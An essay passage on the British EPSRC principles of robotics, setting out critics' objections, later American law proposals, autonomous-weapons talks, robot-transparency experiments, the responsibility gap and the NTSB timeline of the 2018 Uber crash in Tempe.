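The phrase "as far as is practicable" is the weakest part of rule 2. The philosopher Vincent Müller, who broadly agreed with the principles, objected in *Legal vs. ethical obligations* (2017) that nobody can normally claim to obey the law only as far as is practicable. He wanted the drafters to explain the phrase or remove it. It makes some sense if it applies to the balance between a robot's usefulness and a right such as privacy. British safety law also limits many employers' duties to what is "reasonably practicable", but that limit is part of the legal duty, whereas rule 2 seems to limit the duty to obey the law. The version for the general public omits the phrase, so it is stricter than the version for professionals.

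Rule 3 mainly concerns manufacturers and the processes they follow. A maker breaches it by skipping the work that would make a robot safe, even if the robot never hurts anyone. The drafters pointed to the safety marks, standards and software tests that already apply to household appliances and toys, and wanted the robotics industry to adopt or develop similar ones as soon as possible, including ones for protection against hackers. Tests before sale would reassure the public and show firms exactly what they had to do. In Bryson's view, the rule's opening statement that robots are products is also meant to stop makers from escaping liability by claiming that robots are unique. She thinks a robot's manufacturer should have the same responsibility as the manufacturer of a car or a power tool.

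Product rules do not cover every robot. Müller notes that some are not legally products, because nobody sells them. A university that builds a robot for its own corridors has no customer, so rule 3's comparison with toys and appliances is less helpful there.

A reader of Winfield's blog argued that safe design would not be enough, because a robot that chooses its own way to reach a goal needs built-in ethical standards to check its choices. Winfield disagreed. Engineers know reasonably well how to make a machine safe, through good design, standards and rigorous testing, but he thought making one behave ethically was far beyond them. He compared a safe autonomous robot to a domestic animal, which people expect to be safe without expecting it to make moral judgments. His position is close to Murphy and Woods's preference for operational morality, and it allowed the drafters to write rule 3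 without deciding whether a robot could ever be moral.

The drafters found rule 4 the hardest to word. They liked the idea of robot toys and companions for people who cannot keep a pet. But once someone becomes attached to a robot, its manufacturer could claim that the robot has needs and charge the owner or family for meeting them. Rule 4 lets a robot seem intelligent, as long as anyone who owns or meets it can find out what it really is and perhaps what it is for. Boden and colleagues suggested a visible barcode, or a database where a parent could look up what a child's robot does.

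The semi-legal version of rule 4 restricts how people design robots, while the general version restricts the use of an illusion. The general version would therefore also cover a company that sends children messages saying a robot dog is hungry and needs a paid upgrade, even if the company did not design the dog. But the general version does not require transparency, so a company that exploited nobody could comply with it even if its customers had no way of finding out what the robot was.

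Some roboticists objected that deception is the whole point of certain robots, such as one that makes a lonely person feel less alone by seeming to care. Bryson replied that experiments should test whether the deception is necessary. People become deeply involved with fictional characters while knowing that they are fictional, so a robot may be able to comfort someone without fooling anyone. If experiments showed that deception was necessary, people could then argue about whether the benefit justified it. Winfield, by contrast, accepted that some adults want the strongest possible illusion, with sex robots as the likely example. He was more concerned about children and people with cognitive impairments, who may not be able to tell that it is an illusion.

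Another reader worried about robots being passed off as more capable machines than they are. A hospital might save money by presenting cheap robot nurses as robot doctors, and an ordinary patient would not know the difference. The wording of rule 4 would hardly apply, because everyone could see that these were machines, but it would help to follow the commentary's suggestion that people should be able to find out what a robot was made to do.

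### The car and the dog

The other rules depend on Rule 5 in practice, because a duty is of little use to an injured person who cannot find out who owes it. The drafters compared cars with pets. In Britain a government agency, the DVLA, records the person responsible for each car, known as the registered keeper. At the time, nobody had to register as the owner of a dog or cat, so if an unknown dog bit someone, the victim had to ask around to find the owner.

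The drafters chose the car as the better model. Somebody has to be able to stop a robot that is causing harm, and the people it has harmed may want compensation. Bryson gives the example of hearing a horrible noise and finding an empty car embedded in your house. You can trace the owner from the number plate or, in the worst case, from a serial number, and the same should be possible with a robot. She thought drones had since proved the drafters right, and that some countries were dealing with them through the kind of mandatory licensing the drafters had recommended.

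Boden and colleagues offered two ways of putting rule 5 into practice.

- A licence and register like the one for cars would record who is responsible for each robot. It could cover every robot, or only those whose owner is not obvious, such as one that roams outdoors or works in a school or hospital.
- A searchable online licence would come with every robot. It would list the designer or manufacturer as well as the person who acquired the robot, and could also describe what the robot does, which would help with rule 4.

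The online licence would probably be more useful after an accident, because it lists two parties that may be at fault. The car-style register is simpler and easier to keep up to date. Either would need an official body to run it, a mark on each robot that a bystander can read, and a penalty for owners who sell a robot without updating the entry. The drafters left these details open and called for more consultation. Rule 5 is the only rule that designers, builders and users could not carry out on their own, because a register needs someone with the authority to make people use it.

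Müller also objected to the words "the person", because the user, the seller and the manufacturer usually all have legal responsibility for a robot. The manufacturer will typically be a company, so the rule should refer to a "legal person", a term that covers companies and public bodies as well as human beings. The commentary deals with much of this. It allows people to share or transfer liability, for example when a design fault and a user's modification together cause a malfunction, and it suggests that the law might require insurance. The drafters saw the register as "a place to start" for the injured person, and left the courts to decide how much each party should pay.

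Edwards thought existing law had adequate models for robots in negligence, product liability and the rules on animals, though the results might need some adjustment. She raised a doubt about robots that learn, because negligence requires foreseeable harm and a manufacturer might not be able to foresee what its robot will do after a few months among people. A register would lead the victim to the manufacturer, but the manufacturer could still argue that it had not been careless.

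### Seven messages to roboticists

Along with the rules, the group wrote seven messages for robotics researchers and the industry. The first expresses the belief that robots can do immense good and that responsible research deserves encouragement. The group first added this midway as a "0th" rule, because the other rules risked sounding negative. It then warned that bad practice by a few hurts everyone, and asked roboticists to address the public's obvious concerns and show that they are committed to the best standards. It also wanted them to work with social scientists, lawyers, philosophers and artists, and to ask whether there are limits to what they should publish. The group supported open-source software, but wondered what would happen if inexperienced hackers could use it to control robots. Finally, it asked roboticists to contact journalists who publish false stories about robots.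 Unlike the rules, most of the messages have a clear subject, "we", meaning roboticists. Several are about reputation. The group feared ending up like genetic modification scientists, whose statements to the press it thought no longer had any effect.

### The national security exception

The exception in rule 1 was already in Edwards's draft, and it was the part of the principles Winfield liked least. Bryson recalls that most people at the retreat had pacifist wishes that a plain ban would have satisfied. But armies were already using robots as weapons, and the group thought that an unenforceable law may do more harm than good. They also feared that the other four rules would lose their influence if the first was one everyone knew to be false. Edwards observed that the military paid for much of the most advanced robotics research. A plain ban would therefore have put some leading researchers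 in breach of the first rule. Winfield called the exception a "pragmatic compromise" and hoped it would let roboticists who worked for the military accept the principles as a whole.

This is a reasonable argument, because the exception applies only to rule 1. Someone who designs an armed robot for an army still has to comply with the law under rule 2, follow a safe design process under rule 3, and make it possible to find out who is responsible for the robot under rule 5. If the drafters had banned armed robots outright, military designers could have ignored all five rules.

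But the exception has no clear limit. The first reader to comment on Winfield's post wrote that "national security" can mean anything, depending on one's politics. The rule does not specify who decides whether a weapon serves national security, and the government that buys the weapon will normally decide. It is also unclear whether the exception covers the police. Bryson later explained that the principles allow lethal robots only in war. In policing, she argued, an officer may kill only in self-defence, and a robot has no self to defend. But police may also kill to protect someone else, and the rule's wording would let a government argue that an armed police robot for terrorist attacks serves national security.

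Müller made nearly the opposite criticism, arguing that rule 1 with its exception mostly restates the law, because European countries already reserve weapons of war for the state and license some small firearms for private use. If the drafters wanted to go further, for example by keeping armed robots from the police, they needed a specific reason to treat robots differently from other weapons. Müller doubted that the rule belonged in the list, let alone at the top. The roboticist Noel Sharkey wanted a stricter rule. His *Why robots should not be delegated with the decision to kill* (2017) criticized rule 1 in detail on ethical, legal and other grounds, focusing on security and armed conflict.

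Some robot makers have since made promises of their own. In an open letter of October 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other companies pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so, and to review customers' plans where possible. It is clear who the pledge applies to, and it goes further than rule 1, which does not require designers to consider what customers do later. But it is voluntary, and the companies added that they did not object to existing technology that states use to defend themselves, which leaves room for much the same exception as the British drafters made.

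International talks, by contrast, concern autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human's approval once someone has switched them on. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the person operating such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. A drone whose human operator makes every decision to fire is not an autonomous weapon. Rule 1 does not distinguish between the two and allows both, but only for national security.

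Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that also covers mines and blinding lasers. Its latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreement to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), a group of government experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted binding rules by the end of 2026. The month before the conference, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

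Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a new treaty that would ban those that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrict the rest. The treaty would bind states, which rule 1 constrains least because its national security exception in effect lets them decide for themselves. But unless enough of the major military powers agree to the treaty, they will continue to act as the exception allows.

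### The rules in the hospital

Rule 3 clearly applies to the delivery robot that knocked down a patient, though Rule 1 does not, because nobody built the robot to hurt people. If the maker never tested what happens when the wireless link drops, it breached Rule 3 because its design process did not assure safety. If the test showed a danger and the maker sold the robot anyway, the case against it is worse.

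The hospital is harder to hold responsible. Putting one supervisor in charge of twelve robots was not a design decision, so rule 3 does not cover it. Only rule 2 does, and it requires the hospital to operate its robots lawfully. Whether it did depends on existing law, such as a hospital's ordinary duty to take reasonable care of its patients. Murphy and Woods's deployment law would have applied more directly, because it covers the robot together with the people who supervise it.

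Rule 4 applies only marginally. If the robot has a friendly face and says "excuse me" as it approaches, a patient may assume that it has seen her and stay where she is. She may know that it is a machine, so its machine nature is transparent in the sense of rule 4, but still be wrong about what it can sense. A light that shows when the robot has detected someone would help her more than a barcode.

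A car-style register would presumably list the robot under the hospital's name, since the hospital keeps and uses it. The online licence would also name the maker. In an ordinary hospital the register would help a patient little, because she already knows which hospital she is in. It would help more if a contractor owned the robots and supervised them from another city. She might then have no idea whom to write to, and the register would let her find out without relying on the hospital.

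The register would not include the company that installed the wireless network or the supervisor. It probably shouldn't include the supervisor, who neither owned the robot nor chose how many robots to watch. The recorder that Murphy and Woods wanted in every robot, not the register, would record that the link had dropped for 3 seconds. The register also would not settle whether the maker had warned the hospital, or how much of the compensation each of them should pay. The patient would know whom to ask, but she or her lawyer would still have to prove the case.

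## 2016–2020: Objections to the British principles and later law sets

Critics met in Sheffield on 4 April 2016 to review the British principles, which had been online for five years. The AISB, Britain's leading society for AI research, hosted the workshop, and the organisers asked contributors whether the principles were correct, whether they covered enough and whether anyone could use them. Tony Prescott, a psychologist and roboticist at the University of Sheffield, chaired the workshop and wrote one of the more critical papers. Two of the principles' drafters, Winfield and Bryson, helped to organise it. Prescott and Szollosy, who edited the papers for the journal *Connection Science* in 2017, report that participants voted on fourteen proposals and adopted nine, but their voting figures show only seven majorities.

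### Do the principles only repeat the law?

This complaint is as old as the principles. In October 2010 an anonymous reader of Edwards's blog asked what her rules could do that ordinary law could not. Making designers or owners "vicariously liable for the deeds of their bots" would be enough, the reader thought, because accident law, contract law and human rights law would then apply to whatever a robot did. Edwards agreed with most of this, replying that the rules contained nothing new to the law apart from "a little" in the two that the group had added to her three. She had meant them as a blueprint for designers and a reassurance for the public, not as advice to lawyers, and said readers could call them a charter or a code of conduct if they preferred.

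The reader's remedy would change the law. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay when an employee wrongfully injures somebody at work, so a court normally has to find that the employee did something wrong, such as being careless. A robot can't be careless in the legal sense. In the hospital example, a court could apply ordinary negligence and ask whether the maker or the hospital took reasonable care. Otherwise lawmakers would have to create a new strict liability that makes one of them pay regardless of fault. Existing law supplies models, as Edwards said, but somebody still has to choose one.

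Müller agreed with the general direction of the principles but thought they confused legal obligations, which people must already meet, with ethical demands, which go further. The drafters used "should" for both, so a designer may mistake a legal duty for advice, decide not to follow it and end up in court. Müller also thought the drafters had made too few demands of their own because they had restated the law.

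His criticism does most damage to Edwards's defence. If the rules are a blueprint for designers who don't know the law, those designers especially need to know which parts are compulsory. Müller did not rewrite the rules himself, but a version of rule 4 that followed his advice might look like this:

- Legal obligation: "If you sell robots in the UK, you must not mislead buyers about what they are or what they can do."
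- Ethical demand: "Even if nobody is buying, let the people who live with your robot find out what it is."

Müller wanted the drafters to distinguish people who make money from robots from those who don't, such as university researchers. He also asked them to say whether the rules applied outside Britain and whether they wanted any law changed. He suggested changing the Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, a British surveillance law. Rule 2 requires designers to respect both existing laws and privacy, but it doesn't cover cases where they think a law violates privacy.

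Bryson didn't really dispute that the principles repeat the law. She said the drafters wanted to communicate that responsibility for a robot is no different from responsibility for any other product made and sold in the UK, so existing law should be adequate. They thought people needed to be told this because robots are charismatic. All of the drafters had seen people become strikingly confused about what robots are, and they feared that companies and governments would exploit this confusion by presenting robots as responsible for human lives. Repeating the law is useful if someone is likely to pretend that it doesn't apply. Vague wording also stays accurate longer than an exact statement of the law. Britain changed its data protection law in 2018 and its rules on misleading consumers in 2025, so Müller's version would have needed at least two revisions.

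Edwards and Müller disagreed about rule 5, which says that the person with legal responsibility for a robot "should be attributed". Edwards thought it added a little to the law, while Müller thought it clearly restated an existing legal obligation, because courts already determine who is liable. Müller is right about the semi-legal wording. But the version for a general audience requires that people can find out who is responsible, and the register that the drafters suggested would have created a new duty.

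Two other commentators thought the drafters had relied too much on existing categories. Paula Boddington's *EPSRC principles of robotics* warns that a robot's task may be hard to identify within a larger system of people and machines, and suggests separating the ethics of design from the ethics of use. That would help to distinguish the maker's part in the hospital accident from the hospital's. Aurora Voiculescu's *Reflections on the EPSRC principles of robotics* traces many of the principles' difficulties to the lack of a clear but flexible definition of a robot. One of Edwards's readers had raised the same problem in 2010, asking whether a watch or a remote-controlled drone would count as a robot.

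### Are robots just tools?

Rule 1 calls robots "multi-use tools", and Boden and colleagues' commentary on rule 2 calls them "just tools". In *Robots are not just tools*, Prescott (2017) accepted that most current robots are little more than tools, but objected that the drafters had turned this description into a claim about what any robot must be. He argued that a robot could be both a tool and a companion, and that calling it "just" a tool hides the questions this raises. He also saw no basis for insisting that a robot's intelligence or emotions could never be real, since scientists still disagree about what these are in humans.

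Prescott separated what robots are from how people see them, which gives four combinations.

| | People see robots as tools unless the design misleads them | People see more than a tool, however plain the design |
|---|---|---|
| Robots are only tools | The issues are makers' and users' duties, and deception. Prescott places the British principles here | People may value their relationship with a robot, or believe that it suffers when it doesn't |
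| Robots can have significant psychological capacities | People may mistreat robots that can suffer, without realising it | People will have to live alongside a new kind of being |

Bryson replied that nobody could deny that robots are artefacts, since people make them. She added that if AI ever changed what it means to be a machine, a maker could still comply with rule 4 by being open about the changed machine. Her argument supports the wording of rule 4 but not the phrase "just tools", because being manufactured doesn't settle whether a thing can suffer. Prescott cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who rejected the idea that being artefacts prevents robots from being conscious.

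Bryson doesn't claim that suffering robots are impossible. She argues that robots are owned, that owning a person is wrong, and that people are therefore obliged not to build robots that are like persons. She compares building a robot that can suffer to putting faulty brakes on a car. The disagreement is over whether people could meet this obligation. Unlike faulty brakes, suffering in a machine has no agreed test. Prescott cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's warning that engineers might unknowingly build a robot that suffers. He also points out that Bryson suggested in 2009 that existing robots might meet some common criteria for a simple kind of consciousness, though she later argued that consciousness alone may not earn a robot moral concern.

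Comparisons with animals, children and companies suggest that whether people should be held responsible for what robots do hardly depends on robots being tools.

A dog has moods and can suffer, and most people think its owner owes it decent treatment. But when it bites somebody, the victim still seeks compensation from the owner. Similarly, if robots turned out to have feelings, their owners would gain duties towards the robots and keep their duties towards everyone else.

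Children are a harder comparison, because they eventually become responsible for themselves. English parents don't automatically pay for the damage a child does, though they may have to if they supervised the child badly, and a court can hold an older child liable. If robots ever developed in a similar way, the words "humans, not robots" in rule 2 would eventually become false. But a maker designs, tests and sells its robots, which gives it much more control over them than a parent has over a teenager, so the maker's responsibility should last longer.

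Companies are the best counterexample to the drafters' reasoning, because people create and own them, yet courts treat them as legal persons that can hold money and lose lawsuits. Being an owned artefact doesn't rule out legal responsibility, so a legislature could make robots legal persons too. Prescott and Szollosy note that members of the European Parliament were considering a similar idea in 2017, under the name "electronic persons". But a robot would have only as much money as somebody gave it, so a maker could use a nearly penniless robot to shield itself from an injured patient's claim, much as some owners use shell companies. This is a strong argument against making robots liable, however intelligent or sensitive they are.

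The drafters could have dropped "tools" and kept everything that rules 2, 3 and 5 require of people, because those rules depend on people being able to redesign a robot, switch it off and pay for the damage. Müller also held that even autonomous robots do not take ethical responsibility away from humans, and he thought the existing legal rules for attributing liability might well be enough even in difficult cases. In Prescott's experience, members of the public often most want to discuss conscious or superintelligent machines, and telling them that robots are just tools could sound condescending.

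Szollosy (2017), in *EPSRC Principles of Robotics*, made the more sweeping objection that the principles failed because the drafters started from an outdated humanism, whose simplified human being never existed or will soon disappear as technology changes people. He wanted any new principles to start from the idea that human beings are "plural and contingent". This matters for rule 4, which treats "vulnerable users" as a distinct group, although almost anyone may be vulnerable after a bereavement or an operation. It matters much less for responsibility, because an investigator doesn't need a theory of human nature to find out who decided that a delivery robot would keep moving.

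### Deceptive design and companion robots

Rule 4 bans exploiting vulnerable users through deceptive design. Prescott cites a 2006 argument by Robert and Linda Sparrow that every robot companion is deceptive because no robot can be a genuine social partner. If they are right, rule 4 arguably bans companion robots for vulnerable people. The drafters clearly didn't intend that, since they welcomed robot toys for people who cannot keep pets.

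Prescott doubted that transparency would make people see robots as tools. In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animation of moving geometric shapes, and viewers described the shapes as living beings, mostly people. Owners of the Tamagotchi, a crude digital pet on a tiny screen, felt a strong urge to care for it. The animation's viewers knew it was a cartoon, so Prescott concluded that people can respond sincerely to a robot without being fooled.

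Bryson had said much the same about fictional characters, but she concluded that companion robots could probably work without deception, which supports rule 4. Prescott thought openness would not stop people from becoming attached, which makes rule 4 less useful. Both may be right, in which case the rule places little burden on makers but protects customers less than the drafters hoped, because someone who knows her robot dog is a machine may still pay to stop it whimpering. Prescott disclosed a commercial interest, as he was a director of a company that develops companion robots.

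In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) of the University of Bath tested a narrower point, whether people understand a robot better if they can see how it makes decisions. They used a cheap tracked robot, the R5, whose job was to search a space for people. Its software ranked six drives, from highest priority to lowest: sleeping to save the battery, protecting the motors, scanning ahead while moving, detecting humans, avoiding obstacles in an emergency and roaming. Sleeping ranked first, but its priority started low and rose over time. A screen could show these drives as a diagram, highlighting the active ones as the robot moved.

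In the first experiment, 45 people watched a video of about five minutes of the robot moving around a pen and interacting with a researcher. Twenty-two saw only the robot, and 23 also saw the diagram. Everyone then described the robot's task, why it stopped and what the person was doing. A researcher who did not know which group each answer came from gave each of the three answers up to 2 points.

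| Online experiment | Robot only | Robot and diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, out of 6 | 1.86 | 3.39 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% |
| Average rating of its intelligence, out of 5 | 2.64 | 2.74 |

The second experiment took place over three days at a science centre in Bristol, where 55 adult visitors watched the robot in person for at least three minutes. The researchers switched the diagram on for some periods and off for others, and 27 of the visitors saw it. Those visitors again described the robot more accurately than the rest. In each experiment, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if the diagram made no difference.

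People in the online group without the diagram scored less than a third of the available points, yet 68% of them thought they knew what the robot was trying to do. A patient who feels sure she understands a delivery robot may also be mistaken.

The diagram gave away some of the answers, since one of its labels was for detecting humans and one of the questions was about the robot's task. Such labels are a fair form of transparency, but answers that repeated them could have shown the marker which group they came from. The label was also misleading, because the robot detected "humans" by sensing heat near an obstacle, which the researchers admitted was not particularly accurate. A viewer could think that the robot recognised people, as journalists could with the heat-avoiding robot that Murphy complained about. Clarke's 1994 warning against making a machine's output sound more authoritative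 than it is applies to transparency displays too.

More transparency may also help people blame the right party. Wortham and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who worked with a more transparent robot gave it less of the credit or blame and gave humans more. *Robot Transparency, Trust and Utility* (Wortham and Theodorou, 2017) describes a 2006 study of a hospital where nurses kept wondering whether a robot was supposed to behave as it did or whether they had made a mistake. Some nurses mistook correct behaviour for errors.

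None of this was tested on companion robots, which Wortham and Theodorou suspected might be different. A nurse may see a care robot as a tool for monitoring a patient while the patient sees it as company. They suggested that people value a companion because it seems to want something for itself and to have chosen them, so owners might value a robot less if it is open about having no wishes. They called this only a hypothesis, and still hoped to build a transparent robot that people found engaging. They also noted that people find television companionable while knowing that it has no interest in them, which complicates the hypothesis.

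Wortham's later thesis, *Using other minds*, has relevant evidence. People who watched a robot on video became much more confident that they understood it when it talked, so Wortham suggested that talking robots may deceive more easily than silent ones. People also liked an animal-like robot more than a very similar mechanical-looking one and thought it more intelligent. The animal shape drew their attention away from the transparency measures, which then helped less. Companion robots are usually the ones that talk and look like animals, so a diagram on a screen probably works worst for the robots to which rule 4 matters most. The drafters' alternative, a database where a relative can look up what the robot does, doesn't depend on the owner's attention.

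### Laws for operators, builders and firms

While critics argued over the wording of the British principles, three Americans wrote new sets of laws. Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, presented his in a 2016 lecture and published it the next year as *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data*. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, proposed three rules in the *New York Times* in September 2017. The law professor Frank Pasquale published four in his book *New Laws of Robotics* (2020).

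| Author | What the laws require | Whom they bind |
|---|---|---|
| Balkin | Operators are "information fiduciaries" towards their users, clients and customers. They also have duties to the general public, and the main one is to avoid "algorithmic nuisance" | The people and organisations that operate robots, algorithms and AI |
| Etzioni | An AI system is subject to every law that applies to its human operator, must disclose that it is not human, and may not keep or reveal confidential information without its source's explicit approval | Worded for the system, but meant for its operator |
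| Pasquale | Robots and AI should complement professionals and not replace them, should not "counterfeit humanity", should not intensify zero-sum arms races, and must always indicate who created, controls and owns them | Worded for the systems, but meant for the people who build them |

Balkin's laws are the clearest about whom they address, because their grammatical subject is the operator. He thought people who fear or blame robots often imagine a little person inside the program, and he wanted the law to deal with the relationship between those who use the technology and those it affects. This gives a basis for holding people responsible without claiming that robots are tools.

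Balkin also partly met Müller's complaint by building new duties out of recognisable legal ones. A fiduciary, such as a doctor or lawyer, must act in good faith towards clients and may not exploit what they reveal. In law, a nuisance is something like factory smoke that spoils the neighbours' use of their land, and they need not show that the factory meant harm. By analogy, Balkin held that operators may not use their computing power to push the costs of their business onto the public. He was thinking mainly of decisions about people, such as scoring and classifying them, but the idea fits the hospital corridor fairly well. A hospital that gives one supervisor twelve robots saves on wages at the expense of patients who are injured.

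Etzioni accepted the objection that existing law is enough, with one amendment. He wanted the common law to rule out the excuse "My A.I. did it", even where the operator could not have understood or anticipated what the system did. This would address the concern of the reader who had told Edwards that unforeseeable behaviour might leave nobody who could fairly be blamed, but a careful operator may still find it unfair to be held responsible.

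Etzioni's disclosure rule is narrower than rule 4. A companion robot could be as charming as its maker liked if it disclosed that it was not human, so the conflict with companion robots largely disappears. Disclosure is also much easier to check than whether a design is "deceptive". But a robot dog complies without disclosing anything, and could still beg its owner for paid upgrades. Müller had expected that makers would rarely pass off a robot as a living thing, given the state of robot hardware. Etzioni's rule also covers software that writes messages or speaks on the telephone, where users cannot see a body that would show it is a machine.

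Pasquale set out his reasons in an article for Brooklyn Law School, where he taught at the time. He directed his laws at "the people building robots, not the robots themselves". He doubted that Asimov's laws could settle even whether to allow self-driving cars, which might prevent many thousands of deaths a year but put hundreds of thousands of drivers out of work. Of all the laws in these sets, his law about professionals best meets Müller's request for ethical demands that clearly go beyond existing law. Pasquale wanted machines to take over dangerous or degrading work, with fair pay and a route into other roles for the workers they displace. He wanted them to assist nurses, teachers and others whose work is fulfilling. A hospital robot that carries linen would probably meet this standard by freeing nurses to spend time with patients, but one that replaced nurses' visits would not.

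He was stricter about deception than the British drafters. He thought hospitals, schools, police stations and even factories had little to gain and much to lose from putting software in humanoid bodies. He would presumably still allow animal-shaped companions.

Pasquale's identification law improves on rule 5, which leaves unclear who "the person" is, by naming creators, controllers and owners. For robots that change after they leave the factory, he would require the original creator to build in constraints that record what influences the robot and prevent bad outcomes. Anyone who hacks or disables those constraints becomes responsible for what the robot does wrong. This addresses Edwards's worry about learning robots, because a court can examine a maker's failure to include the constraints. It doesn't cover the ordinary case in which a customer retrains the robot with the maker's permission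 and the constraints turn out to be too weak.

Etzioni and Pasquale wrote for people but made the machine the subject of their sentences, as Murphy and Woods had done in two of their three laws. *The 5 Laws of Robotics*, probably written in 2023 by the trade group Silicon Valley Robotics, did the same. Under its laws, robots should not kill, should obey the law, and should be good products, truthful and identifiable. The explanations are about people and firms, and the set closely follows the British one, although it allows possible exceptions to the weapons rule for first responders as well as armed forces. The group criticises most such lists as "ethical hand wringing" that ignores who would be responsible. Its own five laws don't identify anyone either, but it goes further in its proposals for a robot registry, independent ethical review boards, and ombudspeople to deal with the public.

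Governments have also adopted similar principles. In 2023 Bryson advised a doctoral student to use the OECD's 2019 AI principles, which China and the other G20 members had also accepted. She claimed that the British group had come up with the same five in a slightly different order. The main difference, in her view, was that the OECD replaced the weapons rule with one about human wellbeing. The OECD addresses its principles to everyone who plays an active part in an AI system's life, which is about as broad as the British heading.

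The newest sets partly return to rules for machines. In January 2025 the management scholar Dariusz Jemielniak proposed in *IEEE Spectrum* adding a law to Asimov's that forbids a robot or AI to deceive people by impersonating a human. The rule is addressed to the machine, but he also called for mandatory disclosure and legal enforcement, which would fall on firms. The constitutions that Sermanet and colleagues generated for Google DeepMind's robots the same year apply only to the model that reads them.

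## 2018–2026: Accidents and the people held responsible

Etzioni's rule against the excuse "My A.I. did it", like most of the rules written since Clarke's articles, is based on the assumption that somebody behind the machine can fairly be held responsible for what it does. Andreas Matthias, who worked at the University of Kassel's computing centre in Germany, had already argued that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what some machines do.

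### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with the usual way of dividing responsibility for machines. A manual describes what a machine will do, so an operator who follows it gains control of the machine and takes on responsibility for it. If the machine departs from its manual, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is responsible.

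Learning machines upset this arrangement, and the argument can be set out in four steps.

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for something only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose between suitable alternatives.
2. Some machines keep learning while they work, so the rules they act on change after they leave the factory. The manufacturer can't predict what such a machine will do, and often can't inspect what it has learned.
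3. The operator can't control it either, because it works too fast, has information the operator lacks, or would cost too much to supervise.
4. So nobody had enough control over some of the harm these machines do to be fairly held responsible for it.

Matthias called this the responsibility gap. He thought giving up such machines was unrealistic, so moral practice and the law would have to deal with the gap. One of his examples is an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that can change the way it walks. It learns that galloping saves battery power, gallops around the apartment and injures a small child. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents only switched on a toy.

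In October 2010 the reader of Edwards's blog who objected to her second law raised much the same problem without mentioning Matthias. The reader wrote that if neither the maker nor the user could have foreseen what happened, either there is no moral agent or people start to think of the robot as the agent. The reader also asked why robots should have to be free of error when nobody requires that of planes and cars.

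The main question is how much a person has to foresee. Suppose the hospital's delivery robots learn from their rounds. Patients usually step aside when a robot keeps coming, so the robots gradually learn to brake later, and one of them knocks down a patient who can't move quickly. No engineer predicted that accident, but an engineer chose to let the robots learn their braking distance, and the maker could have set a minimum that learning couldn't change. Sony could likewise have limited the dog's speed, whatever gait it used.

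Matthias accepted a little of this, allowing in a footnote that the manufacturer of a learning lift might be responsible for selling it if the manual did not properly advertise the dangers. But he denied that a known error rate could settle the matter, because a statistic can't rule out errors. That seems wrong. A brewery that knows one bottle in a million will burst can't predict which one, but people still expect it to compensate a customer who loses an eye. The brewery can decide whether to use thicker glass from the error rate alone. The remaining gap covers only harm of a kind that competent engineers had no reason to expect.

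Matthias also mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together. The first step of his argument is about when it is fair to blame people, so a legislature could still make a robot dog's manufacturer strictly liable for the child's injury.

### Too many people, and the nearest one

Often the difficulty is the opposite, because many people each had a little control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* says that complex technology makes it harder to identify who is responsible for an accident. One engineer chose a sensor, another wrote the braking rule, a manager cut the staffing and an official never asked for test results. Each can truthfully say that the accident would not have happened without the others.

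In practice, blame is rarely spread that widely. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that it tends to fall on the human operator nearest the machine, even one who barely controlled it. She called this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, because the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. Her cases included the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, where automated systems had left the operators and pilots with a confusing picture.

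The supervisor of the twelve hospital robots would be an obvious moral crumple zone, since he or she couldn't have stopped the robot once the link dropped. But some operators who take the blame did have control, and the idea is only useful if it helps people distinguish them from those who didn't.

### Tempe, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crosswalk where she crossed. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, the only person in the car, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

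The best account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents. NTSB investigators reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's data and cameras.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Uber's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|---|
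| 5.6 | 44 mph (71 km/h) | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Reclassifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Finds an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
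| 1.2 | 43 mph | Finds a bicycle fully in the car's path, recognises an emergency and holds off braking | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | Disengages | Takes the wheel |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

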